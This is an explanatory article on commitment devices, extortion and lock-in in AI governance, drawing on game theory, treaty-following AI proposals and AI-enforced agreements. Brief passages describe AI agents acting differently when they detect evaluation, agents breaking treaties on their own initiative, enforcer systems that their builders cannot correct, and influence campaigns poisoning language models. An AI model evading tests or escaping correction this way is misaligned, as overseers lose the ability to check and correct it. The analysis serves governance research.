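# Binding Commitments, Extortion and Premature Lock-in in AI Governance

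## What commitments, threats and lock-in are

A person, firm or state makes a commitment when it removes or penalises some of its own later options so that others will expect it to behave in a certain way. Signing a contract is a commitment, and so is burning the bridge behind one's own army. A commitment device is the contract, institution or machine that makes a commitment hard to break. Most of the theory grew out of the study of wage talks, price haggling and nuclear deterrence. It is relevant to AI because an AI system might one day enforce terms even against the government or company that built it.

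Suppose two rival powers are each close to building AI with large military uses. Both would rather sign a treaty limiting the technology than race to build it, but each expects the other to cheat. So they jointly build AI systems whose only goal is to uphold the treaty, arm those systems well enough to stop either power from breaking it, and leave neither power any way to cancel it later. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes a similar idea, which it calls speculative: groups with serious disagreements could design AI systems around a compromise and then give those systems the power to enforce it.

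If the arrangement works, A and B no longer need to trust each other, but it also creates two dangers. The first is coercion. A government that can build a machine to uphold a treaty against its own later wishes can build one to carry out a threat in the same way. Suppose A sets up a system that will wreck B's power grid unless B hands over a border province, and A's leaders cannot call it off. B would normally doubt that A would start a ruinous conflict over a province, but that doubt no longer helps B resist the demand. The second danger is permanence. Thirty years later, the people of both countries may agree that a clause was a mistake, such as a ban on medical research that proved harmless, but the systems will keep enforcing it.

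### Why giving up an option can help

People can gain by having fewer choices, though this seems odd. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the standard explanation in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He wrote that in bargaining, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

In his example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer can claim that he will not go above $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He now has good reason to refuse any price above $16,000, and the seller can accept that amount or lose the sale.

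The bet works only if the seller sees it and understands it. Even then, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses, which would leave the third party with nothing. If the seller has already bound himself to a minimum of $19,000, there is no sale. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely and everyone knows it. There, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. But if people in that society have to bargain by letter, two of them may sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives, and neither can then back out. He thought it remarkable that the real world has no simple, universal way for people or nations to commit themselves like this. Most of the available methods are ambiguous, unsure or only occasionally possible. Much of the worry about AI is that it may make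 binding commitments reliable and widely available.

The game of chicken is a simpler example of the same logic. Two drivers, A and B, head towards each other. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second. Only the order of the numbers matters much, except that crashing must be far worse than losing face.

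| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

A's best move is to go straight if A expects B to swerve, and to swerve if A expects B to go straight. If neither driver chooses at random, there are two stable outcomes, one where A yields and one where B does. The payoffs in the table don't determine which one occurs.

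If A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B is watching, the top row of the table is gone. B has to choose between −1 and −1000, and swerves. A gets +1 by removing its own option to swerve. Schelling described this kind of move with a term from accident law, the "last clear chance", in which the committed party arranges matters so that only the other side can still prevent the disaster.

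Throwing out the wheel works only if B sees A do it and can still steer. If B has just thrown out their own wheel, both drivers lose 1000. With these payoffs, and assuming that B would otherwise swerve, throwing out the wheel is worthwhile for A only if the chance that B has already done the same is below one in a thousand.

### Promises, warnings, threats and extortion

People use these four words loosely, and the differences matter for what follows.

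A promise is a commitment to the other party in a bargain, who can release the promiser from it. Any agreement that leaves one side a reason to cheat needs a promise that the other side can enforce. Schelling pointed out that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued. This right is useful to them because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, since the lender would have no hold over it. A threat, by contrast, works only if the victim cannot dissolve the commitment.

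A warning commits the speaker only to the truth of what he says. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article on the ethics of ultimatums, borrows an example from Martin Gunderson to show how a warning differs from a threat. A dancer is warning his partner if he tells her that he will step on her foot by accident unless she keeps time, but he is threatening her if he says that he will do it on purpose.

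Some threats need no special device to be believed. A state that says it will fight if invaded is mostly describing what it would want to do anyway. Schelling cared about the harder case, a threat to do something the threatener would rather not do, before the event or after it, such as retaliating massively for a small encroachment. Such a threat is credible (others have reason to believe that the threatener will carry it out) only if the threatener has changed its own incentives or given up control. The target must also believe that the threatener is reluctant, because there is no point in giving in if the blow is coming anyway. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* reasonably gives this answer to the objection that threateners sometimes hope for a refusal because it gives them an excuse to do what they wanted to do all along. Schelling made the related point that a threat of massive nuclear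 destruction deters only alongside an implicit promise to hold back if the enemy complies. So a machine built to punish B for refusing would also have to spare B just as reliably if B agreed.

Extortion is a demand backed by a threat to leave the target worse off than if the threatener had done nothing, where carrying out the threat also costs the threatener. To tell whether a demand fits, one can compare four outcomes: the default (no demand at all), surrender by the target, the threat carried out after a refusal, and the threat dropped after a refusal. In extortion:

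- the threatener likes surrender best, and likes carrying out the threat less than either dropping it or the default;
- the target likes surrender less than the default;
- the target also likes the carried-out threat less than the default.

Hard bargaining is not extortion by this test, because refusing does not leave the target worse off. A seller who names a high price and says "take it or leave it" is threatening to walk away, a common threat in bargaining, but a buyer who refuses is no poorer than before. If B refuses A's demand for the province, however, B loses its power grid and ends up worse off than if A had never appeared.

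Whether a threat counts as extortion does not depend on whether the demand is fair. Many boycotts of the American civil rights movement could count as extortion, depending on what one takes as the default, even though they demanded fair treatment.

The test's weak point is the default, because the parties often disagree about what it is. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States took a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, which made the Soviet deployment the aggressive step. The Soviet Union considered it normal for countries to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. By that default the American blockade was the aggressive step, so each government could sincerely see the other as the extortionist.

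AI treaties would face the same problem. Suppose A tells B that it will build autonomous weapons without limit unless B signs the treaty. If A would have built them anyway, this is hard bargaining, and A is offering to give something up. If A would build them only to punish a refusal, and at a loss to itself, it is extortion. B may be unable to tell which it is, and A has every reason to claim that it would have built the weapons anyway.

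### Why rivals want to bind themselves at all

If nobody could commit to anything, threats would be weaker, but deals that both sides want could also fail. War is the best-studied example. *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, starts from the puzzle that wars are costly and yet keep happening. Two states could estimate how a war would go and divide the disputed goods accordingly, without fighting. If one side has an 80% chance of winning, a split of roughly 80 to 20 should leave both better off than a war would.

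Fearon gave two main reasons why rational states might still fail to agree. The first is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. The second is that the two sides may find a deal they both like but be unable to commit to it. Fearon thought the common explanation, that states fight because no authority stands above them to police their agreements, was too vague because it leaves out how the missing authority blocks a bargain that would benefit everyone.

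A shift in power is the clearest way, as in this invented example. A declining state and a rising state dispute revenue of 100 a year for two years. War costs each side 10, and the winner takes all the revenue from then on. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30% chance next year.

If they fight now, the declining state can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 and the rising state 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Both would prefer a deal that splits the revenue 80 to 20 each year, which would give them 160 and 40. But next year the rising state could expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it will not settle for 20. The declining state foresees this, and the most it can hope for from peace is the whole 100 this year and 40 next year. That total of 140 is less than the 150 it can expect from fighting now, so it attacks.

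The rising state may sincerely want to keep to 20, but it has no way to make that promise hold once it is strong, so it ends up with 30 instead of the 40 it could have had. Fearon therefore attributed preventive war to the inability to commit rather than to growing power itself, since the same growth would do no harm under a binding treaty. Powell (2006) later argued that much the same mechanism underlies several kinds of conflict that Fearon had listed separately. These include pre-emptive attacks where striking first brings an advantage, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis.

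AI could make such shifts larger and faster. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the argument to conflict between people and AI systems, where jumps in AI capability would keep changing the terms that each side could demand. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to states and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one of them develops superintelligence. In the opening case, if A believes that B will soon be far ahead, A is the declining state and faces the calculation above. Both would benefit greatly from a treaty that B could not break later.

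### Lock-in

The term for such a treaty's permanence is lock-in, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define as a fall in uncertainty. A feature of the world, such as who rules or which values guide the rulers, locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Suppose that before the treaty three quite different international orders each had about a one-in-three chance of prevailing in the long run, and that after it one of them has a 98% chance. This counts as lock-in even though the other two remain possible. Human extinction is another example.

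The probabilities in this definition are those of a very well-informed imaginary observer, not any particular person's guesses. This observer has watched millions of civilisations similar to this one but still treats things like the weather as random. People today can therefore be unsure whether a lock-in has already happened.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives a more familiar definition, in which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". This is close to the everyday idea of a state that nobody can escape, and it works well enough until one has to specify who would make the change and what options they have. In the case of A and B, the people of the two countries cannot alter the treaty. The enforcing systems are physically able to drop a clause at any time, but their makers gave them goals that rule it out. Whether the treaty is "almost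 impossible to change" then depends on whether dropping a clause counts as an option for those systems. Defining lock-in by uncertainty avoids this question, because only the probability that the clause will last matters.

As its proponents admit, the uncertainty definition does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess about how society should look from the settled view of a society that has reflected for a long time and is unlikely, though still willing, to change its mind. Both leave few outcomes likely. A useful term for the rash kind is premature entrenchment, the lock-in of a choice before those making it have had the time or knowledge to choose well.

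Lock-in is not bad by definition, since a lasting guarantee of basic human rights would count as lock-in. An institution can also resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as a democratic vote, and A and B could have written their treaty that way. Either commitment or lock-in can occur without the other. The house buyer's bet was a commitment that fixed nothing beyond one sale, while a civilisation's extinction is a form of lock-in that can happen without anyone having committed to it. Both are present when a commitment device outlasts the people who set it up. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, would make it technically feasible for such a device to last for millions of years.

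## How AI could make commitments binding

People and nations have few reliable ways to bind themselves. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, asks whether AI systems could do better in a world where several of them hold power and none can overrule the rest. She sorts the possibilities into six approaches:

- Transparency: the systems can read each other's workings and so can see what each will do.
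- A central arbitrator: the systems pay for a far more capable one to judge whether each means what it promises.
- Networks of trust: systems that already trust each other vouch for others.
- Automation: a simple device reacts to events in a fixed way, so nobody has to judge anyone's intentions.
- Delegation: a party appoints an agent with different goals to act for it.
- Repetition: a party keeps its word because others can punish it later.

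An ideal approach would cover many kinds of agreement, work for AI systems of any design, and cost less than the deals are worth. None of the six clearly does all three. Governments and companies can also use these approaches to bind themselves with AI, and most of the concrete proposals are meant for them.

Many agreements already hold because the parties expect to deal with each other again, but this is least reliable when the stakes are highest. A party that plans far ahead has reason to be honest while little is at stake, whatever it intends to do later, so its good record is weak evidence of how it will act then. And if it may soon be able to wipe out its rivals, it has few future dealings to protect. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) similarly argues that sanctions and a damaged reputation matter little to a government that is about to gain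 a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. The devices below are meant to hold a government to its word even in that situation.

### An AI that retaliates, or punishes its own builder

A party can sometimes bargain better by handing the decision to someone with different incentives. If a company makes its manager responsible for keeping it in the market rather than for its profits, the manager will fight off a newcomer even at a loss. Newcomers who know this are less likely to try.

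Forethought describes two ways for states to use AI to make commitments binding. In the first, each side gives an AI system the authority to retaliate if the other breaks the deal, even though retaliation no longer makes sense once the threat has failed to deter. In the second, each side gives an AI system the means to damage its own country if its government breaks the deal.

The second version could have prevented the war in the earlier example, where the rising state could not credibly promise to accept 20 in the second year because it could expect 60 from fighting. Suppose the rising state builds a system that will destroy 41 worth of its own assets if it goes to war over the revenue. War is then worth only 19 to it, less than the 20 it would get from peace, so the declining state can believe the promise. The two states get 160 and 40 from peace instead of 150 and 30 from war.

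This assumes the declining state is sure the system would act. If it thinks the chance is only 80%, the assets must be worth more than 50, because 80% of 50 is 40, the gain from cheating. If it thinks the chance is 10%, they must be worth more than 400, twice the total revenue in dispute.

AI systems for enforcing commitments are usually compared to "Dead Hand", a system the Soviet Union apparently built during the Cold War that could launch nuclear retaliation based on sensor readings, with very little human involvement. Nuclear retaliation was Dead Hand's only response, so it was useless against minor violations. Forethought expects an AI version to be much less crude, because it could answer a small violation with a small penalty.

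Dead Hand also shows two ways such a device can fail. As Leskelä remarks, the Soviet government hardly mentioned it to outsiders, and a device can't deter people who don't know about it. Automatic systems can also react to the wrong thing. Nuclear forces have come close to launching by mistake because of unforeseen details, such as unusual weather.

A capable AI system should cause fewer false alarms than a set of sensors, which makes it safer to own, but its threat is less credible because the other side can't inspect it as easily. B's engineers can take apart a simple trigger and work out what it will do, which is much harder with a system that weighs evidence and chooses a proportionate response. Neither kind of device stops a government from weakening the commitment in advance, for example by quietly replacing the assets that the system is supposed to destroy.

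### A jointly built enforcer

Inspection should be easier if the two sides build the device together. Forethought's version of the treaty-enforcing machines in the opening case is an impartial military force that the United States and China set up together and AI systems control. Each side would have to check the systems' goals and weapons, and confirm that the other side hasn't left itself a hidden way in.

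A world police force that enforces treaties has never been feasible with human officers, because any force strong enough to be credible would also be the most valuable political target to capture. AI might change this, because two governments could design an AI enforcer's motives together and, in principle, make those motives tamper-proof and easy to verify. Leskelä makes the related argument that when AI systems build a shared arbitrator, no party can secretly bias the result if several parties of similar ability watch the work.

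That argument holds only if the parties are roughly equal. If A's engineers are years ahead of B's, B is supervising work it doesn't fully understand. Unfortunately, deals between unequal or soon-to-be-unequal powers are the ones that most need an enforcer.

Leskelä also distinguishes a body that only verifies intentions from one that punishes. Parties who disagree about what the rules should be might still accept a verifier, since they only have to believe they will gain from being able to make credible promises. Accepting a punisher is a bigger step because, she notes, once it exists the world no longer has several independent powers in any real sense. A and B would settle their rivalry by putting a third power above them both, and the same design could in theory uphold an entire constitution.

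In a less drastic arrangement, the early members of the European Union gradually merged their trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, currencies, partly to make conflict between them less likely. Goldstein and Salib have proposed, for similar reasons, that rival powers develop the most advanced AI jointly.

Two powers could also agree to grow in step and to answer small violations with small retaliation. The nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War worked roughly like this, with satellites and inspectors to count the missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences, so that both sides stayed vulnerable and had less to gain from cheating. Such a deal can last only if each side can see what the other has, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. AI puts the first two conditions in doubt, because a government might build up the decisive technology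 in secret. Deals that run for a fixed term, or cover only some resources, would need less enforcement.

### Treaty-following AI

Both devices described so far punish violations after they happen. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a way to prevent them. A treaty-following agent carries out its government's instructions but refuses any that would breach a designated treaty. The proposal covers agents that a state uses for many kinds of work, such as logistics, intelligence and military planning.

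The paper gives a good reason why treaties may come to need this help. A government that wants to break a treaty today has to get people to do it, and some will refuse, leak the story to the press or worry about being prosecuted later. AI agents loyal only to the government would be much less of an obstacle. They might even break a treaty on their own initiative to help their government. Other states would find it hard to tell this from a deliberate order, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith.

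In the simplest design, the agent reasons in writing before it accepts a goal or takes a step. It looks for treaty provisions that the plan might breach and considers how to interpret them. If the text is unclear, it turns to other rules of international law or to the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It then estimates how likely a breach is and refuses if the risk is above an acceptable level, which the treaty may define. For example, if a ministry tells an agent to map the weak points of a rival's power grid, and the treaty forbids cyberattacks on power grids, the agent has to decide whether mapping is part of an attack and how sure it needs to be.

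On the legal side, two or more states agree on constraints and promise that all the relevant agents they deploy will be designed to follow them. The treaty can be much longer and more specific than usual because the agents can consult all of it. It could name particular data centres or submarine cables, include rules that take effect only if some future technology arrives, or give each party different duties. Negotiators would still have to agree on these terms, and a longer text is more likely to contain contradictions. The states must also decide which agents the treaty covers. If it covers only those of certain departments, a government can give the forbidden work to another department.

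International law does not clearly attribute an AI agent's actions to the state that deployed it, so a breach by the agent might not count as a breach by the state. An agent that is skilled at legal reasoning and loyal to its government might also use this gap as an excuse, concluding that the treaty does not bind it because it has not signed the treaty and does not act as an organ of any state that has. *Treaty-Following AI* concludes that making the agents legal persons is unnecessary and possibly harmful, since it could blur the state's own responsibility. It favors treating the agents' actions as the state's conduct under the existing law of state responsibility. The parties could write this into the treaty.

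Disputes over interpretation are harder to prevent through drafting. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter considers the ordinary meaning of the words, their context, the treaty's purpose and how the parties have applied the treaty since. A state could publish false accounts of how the parties have applied it, which could mislead the agents unless the agents consult only authenticated records. Studies in 2025 found that a network of pro-Russian websites and accounts was publishing as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models, and in later tests leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time.

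States may also not want neutral interpreters. Government lawyers often pick the defensible reading that suits their employer, and a government will probably want its AI agents to do the same. If both sides' agents do this, they will follow somewhat different readings of the same treaty. The parties could limit the problem by writing their own rules of interpretation and naming a tribunal to apply them.

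Current models are already fairly good at legal argument. Experimenters anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the 2025 Jessup moot court competition, and judges gave them average to superior scores, though they found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. The greater difficulty is knowing how a model reaches its conclusions. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models to identify rules of customary international law, the models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but they had not used that method.

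One reply is that the parties don't need to understand the agents' reasoning. They can stress-test the agents until everyone accepts their rulings, much as people accept the rulings of human judges without reading their minds. This works less well for AI because some models change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation, so an agent could follow the treaty during the tests and ignore it afterwards. The paper acknowledges that today's agents are too unreliable for the scheme and proposes it for more capable ones.

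### Arbitration and confidential monitoring

An agreement also needs a way to establish whether a party has broken it. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how AI systems could settle disputes cheaply. The parties confirm the system's reading of their contract before they sign. If they later disagree, the system gathers documents, interviews both sides, considers the case from several points of view and explains its decision. Money held in escrow then moves automatically. A party that objects can pay a small fee for a deeper review, pay more for human auditors or, as a last resort, go to court.

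The parties could also name as arbitrator an AI model that doesn't exist yet. They would agree today on the wording of a question, a future date, a developer they both trust, and fairness tests that the developer's model must pass before it answers.

Each party has to verify that the arbitrator is neutral, and Forethought thinks that the level of proof needed for the full version is not achievable today. Current AI systems also struggle with conflicting evidence about events in the physical world. Rulings also need a means of enforcement. Courts can enforce a ruling between two companies, and escrow can enforce one over wealth that the parties already have, but neither helps much in disputes between great powers or when someone has promised a share of wealth that does not exist yet.

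Monitoring raises a different problem, because inspectors who can check whether a state is complying can usually learn its secrets too. This has undercut several arms control agreements. An AI auditor might avoid the problem. A and B would agree on the questions, and the auditor would go through all of A's records and ask for anything that seems to be missing. Both sides would get the same report, which would answer the questions and state whether the auditor had good access and whether anyone tried to mislead it. A's data would then be deleted from the auditor's servers.

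For this to work, A must be confident that nothing leaks. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point to trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip. The computer's owner can't read or alter what runs inside, and the chip gives outsiders cryptographic proof of which program it is running. An AI system inside one could learn a secret, use it to judge an offer and then provably forget it, which no human negotiator can do. The protection slows the work by less than 7% on recent Nvidia chips. However, researchers have extracted information from such hardware by studying its timing and memory use patterns.

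B, in turn, worries that A has shown the auditor fake records. A sealed chip doesn't prevent this, because it processes false data the same way as true data. Forethought suggests building systems that try to detect whether they are in a fake environment, and rates the technology as a whole as difficult. It also warns that tools for confidential cooperation would be useful to price-fixers, crime rings and people planning a coup.

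### Programs that read each other's code

In theory, two parties could do without auditors if each handed its decision to a program the other could read. Game theorists have studied this arrangement using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

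Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

Suppose instead that each player submits a program, which reads the other program's source code and chooses an action. The earliest solution, which *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces to work from the 1980s, is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If A switches to any other program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) still uses his definition. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code allows cooperation but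 does not ensure it.

Cooperating only with an exact copy is fragile, since a single extra space in the code would count as a difference. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses two alternatives. The first program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and two such programs do cooperate with each other. The second simulates its opponent and copies what it does. Two of these would simulate each other forever, so each has a small chance, say 10%, of cooperating without running a simulation. The chain of simulations then ends, on average at the tenth program. That program cooperates, so the one simulating it does too, and so on back to the first. A player who always defects against this kind of program gets 4 when it cooperates without simulating and 1 otherwise, for an average of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation.

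The trick can fail with three players because each simulation has to simulate two opponents. If each simulation has a 10% chance of stopping without simulating anyone, it starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the expected number grows without limit.

### What conditional commitments can support

Programs like these are conditional commitments, because what they do depends on what the other side has committed to. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet, 2010) models two-player games in which each player may adopt a device that responds to the other player's device, or decline to adopt one. Each player has a floor, the payoff they can still secure if the other does everything possible to hurt them. The paper proves that, in any such game, every achievable outcome that gives both players at least their floors can be an equilibrium. The devices must not wait on each other endlessly,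 and the paper constructs a set that avoids this.

In the prisoner's dilemma the floor is 1 for each player, so both mutual cooperation and lopsided deals are possible. For example, A's program could check whether B's program always cooperates with it. If B's does, A's tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate, and if B's doesn't, A's defects. B's program could cooperate with exactly that program and defect against any other. A then averages 3.5 and B averages 1.5, and neither can do better by switching programs. B still gets more than the 1 it would have had without commitments.

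The floor can also be far below what a player would have had without commitments, and then the theorem has a worse consequence. Some invented payoffs for the earlier case, where A threatens B's power grid to obtain a province, can illustrate this.

| | B keeps the province | B hands it over |
|---|---|---|
| **A does nothing** | 0, 0 | +2, −2 |
| **A wrecks the grid** | −1, −10 | +1, −12 |

Without commitments, A never wrecks the grid, because that always lowers its payoff by 1, and B never hands over the province, because that always lowers its payoff by 2. Both get 0. With commitments, B handing over the province and getting −2 can be an equilibrium, because the most B can secure if A wrecks the grid is −10. A adopts a device that wrecks the grid unless B is committed to handing over the province, and B's best reply is to make that commitment. B can't protect itself by adopting no device,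 because A's device treats that as a refusal.

Peace is also possible. If B has committed to keep the province whatever A does, A can only lose by attacking. The theorem allows both outcomes and gives no reason to expect one over the other. The devices that let two rivals cooperate can therefore also support extortion, and which one results depends on some further condition, such as who commits first.

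### Confirming what the other side has built

All these devices work only if each side can confirm what the other's system will do. A no longer has to trust B's government, but it has to trust that the machine B built does what B claims.

Schlegel and Sun point out that reading the code is not enough if B can hide part of it or change it after the inspection. Sealed hardware helps by proving which program is running, but it does not show how the program will behave, which is much harder to determine for a large neural network. Leskelä expects advanced AI systems to be about as opaque to each other as human brains are, or worse, since people at least share an evolutionary history. She gives the example of a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Scientists have mapped its wiring but still mostly don't understand how it works.

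The worm comparison may be too pessimistic. A wiring map does not give the strength of every connection, whereas inspectors with full access to an AI system would have every number in it. They could run copies of the system in thousands of staged crises and watch what they do. But the copies might behave differently if they recognise a test. The tests would also not show what B has set up on other machines or changed in the world before the inspectors came.

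Leskelä suggests some less demanding ways to verify promises. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a long history, then A and C can check each other's promises through B. She admits that it is uncertain whether this idea could be turned into a practical scheme. In the longer run, AI systems might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect and understand, if they benefit enough from being trusted. Promises between AI systems would then be unreliable at first, even if the systems were very capable, and become more reliable later. The unreliable period could well coincide with the fast shifts in power that make binding promises valuable.

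Promises are also easier to verify than threats. Someone who stands to gain from a promise will help to check it, and may pay part of the cost. The target of a threat has no such reason to help, and may do better by refusing to check it. Leskelä compares the threatener to a kidnapper, who could hardly hire a lawyer to write a contract obliging him to kill the hostages if nobody pays. She concludes that AI systems would probably find it much easier to commit to cooperation than to extortion.

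She makes an exception for crude automatic devices. A target can understand a simple doomsday machine without help from its owner, while few useful trade agreements are simple enough to run on one. This exception is large because crude devices don't require advances in interpreting neural networks, so credible threats might become available before credible promises do. A state that has agreed under a treaty to inspect its rival's AI systems would also find it hard to avoid noticing a threat built into them.

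### How binding AI commitments are today

Present commitments about AI have the opposite fault, because very little stops the parties from taking them back. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment published a primer on the main type, the if-then commitment. The developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains some dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and to delay release or further development if they are not. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed policies of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would adopt one. Anthropic promised to pause as needed, while Google DeepMind left itself more room by promising either to pause or to "implement additional protocols".

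In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the new rule is that a pause by one developer may achieve little if the others carry on. But the old promise was a weak commitment, because no outside party could hold Anthropic to it and the company could rewrite it when circumstances changed. A commitment to pause if named rivals also paused would have dealt with the competition better, but Anthropic would have needed a reliable way to check whether they had paused.

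Some newer pledges provide for outside checks. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Evaluators who work inside a company can see much more than those who test a finished product. But these pledges are voluntary, so the companies can also ask the evaluators to leave.

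Governments have not gone much further. In September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks, but these oblige neither country to limit anything. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported. An official can publicize a company's breach of the accord, but without legal penalties the company would mainly risk its reputation.

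## When commitment makes extortion profitable, and whether refusing to pay stops it

Even when a device makes a threat credible, whether the threat is profitable also depends on how much the threatener would lose by carrying it out, how badly it would hurt the target, and how often targets refuse. Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing large-scale suffering, goes through these conditions in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, starting with a two-person example.

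Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and care only about money. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of Bob's money. She tells him she will press it unless he pays her $1,000.

| | Change for Alice | Change for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | 0 | 0 |
| **Bob pays** | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| **Bob refuses, Alice backs down** | 0 | 0 |
| **Bob refuses, Alice presses the button** | −500 | −10,000 |

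If nothing binds Alice to her threat, Bob can ignore it, because once he has refused, pressing the button would cost her $500 and bring her nothing. But if a machine will press it whenever Bob refuses, he has to choose between losing $1,000 and losing $10,000, so he pays.

The machine doesn't have to be fully reliable. Bob should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it works, because 10% of $10,000 is the $1,000 she wants. If she asked for only $100, a chance above 1% would be enough, so even a doubtful commitment can support small demands.

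### How many victims have to refuse

Some victims refuse on principle, and others wrongly think that the threat is a bluff. Suppose that Alice's machine always works and that Bob refuses with probability r. Her expected gain is then

1,000(1 − r) − 500r = 1,000 − 1,500r,

which is positive only while r is below two thirds. For a demand D and a cost c of carrying out the threat, extortion pays as long as r is below D/(D + c).

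Refusals below that threshold don't protect anyone. Suppose Alice threatens many people in Bob's position. If they all pay, each loses $1,000. If 60% refuse, Alice still makes an average of $100 per threat, so she continues, and her victims lose an average of 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 10,000 = $6,400. If 70% refuse, she loses an average of $50 per threat and has reason to stop. If she does, nobody loses anything. Refusing makes the victims worse off as a group until enough of them refuse, and those who refuse early bear most of the losses.

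A victim can also lower the threshold by making the threat more expensive to carry out. In Baumann's version, Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. Extortion then pays only if fewer than 29% of victims refuse. But Bob would lose $11,000 instead of $10,000 if Alice carried out her threat anyway. Other people may also be unable to tell whether he built his button to defend himself or to make threats.

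### What AI would change

A commitment device could let a threatener wreck a rival's power grid a little at a time, though it does not make wrecking the grid easier. Carrying out part of a threat is one way to show that the rest is serious. Suppose A's system shuts down one of B's substations each day until B hands over the province. A risks less at each step than it would in a single large attack, and B still has most of its grid to save. Dead Hand could not have made this kind of threat because it had only one response.

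Extortion also works better if the threat hurts the target much more than the threatener. To make such a threat, the threatener has to know what the target cares about, which people and governments can often hide. This is harder to hide when the target is an AI system whose goals others can inspect. If A can read the goals of B's system well enough to trust its promises, A can also see which outcomes are worst according to those goals. Monitoring can also help the threatener. A victim who can pretend to comply while quietly sabotaging what the threatener wanted is a poor target, but an AI auditor might catch the pretence.

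Better prediction could help either side. Suppose Alice and Bob can each simulate the other perfectly. Bob could commit to refusing, in which case Alice would foresee this and leave him alone, but Alice could just as plausibly commit to pressing the button if he doesn't pay, in which case Bob would foresee that and pay. Baumann finds no clear solution even in this simple case. He also discusses an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor has the advantage. If a government binds itself, a far more capable AI system will notice and adjust, whereas the government may not know what the AI system has bound itself to do.

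Carrying out a threat can make third parties fear the threatener, as it does for the mafia, but it can also put them off trading with the threatener. Baumann thinks the damage to reputation usually outweighs the benefit of being feared, though he is far from sure. A victim who gives in invites more threats, so paying $1,000 may end up costing much more than $1,000. The sealed hardware described earlier, in which an AI system can negotiate and then provably forget, could remove this reason to refuse. If nobody else can find out that Bob paid, his payment doesn't attract other extortionists, and Alice keeps her trading partners.

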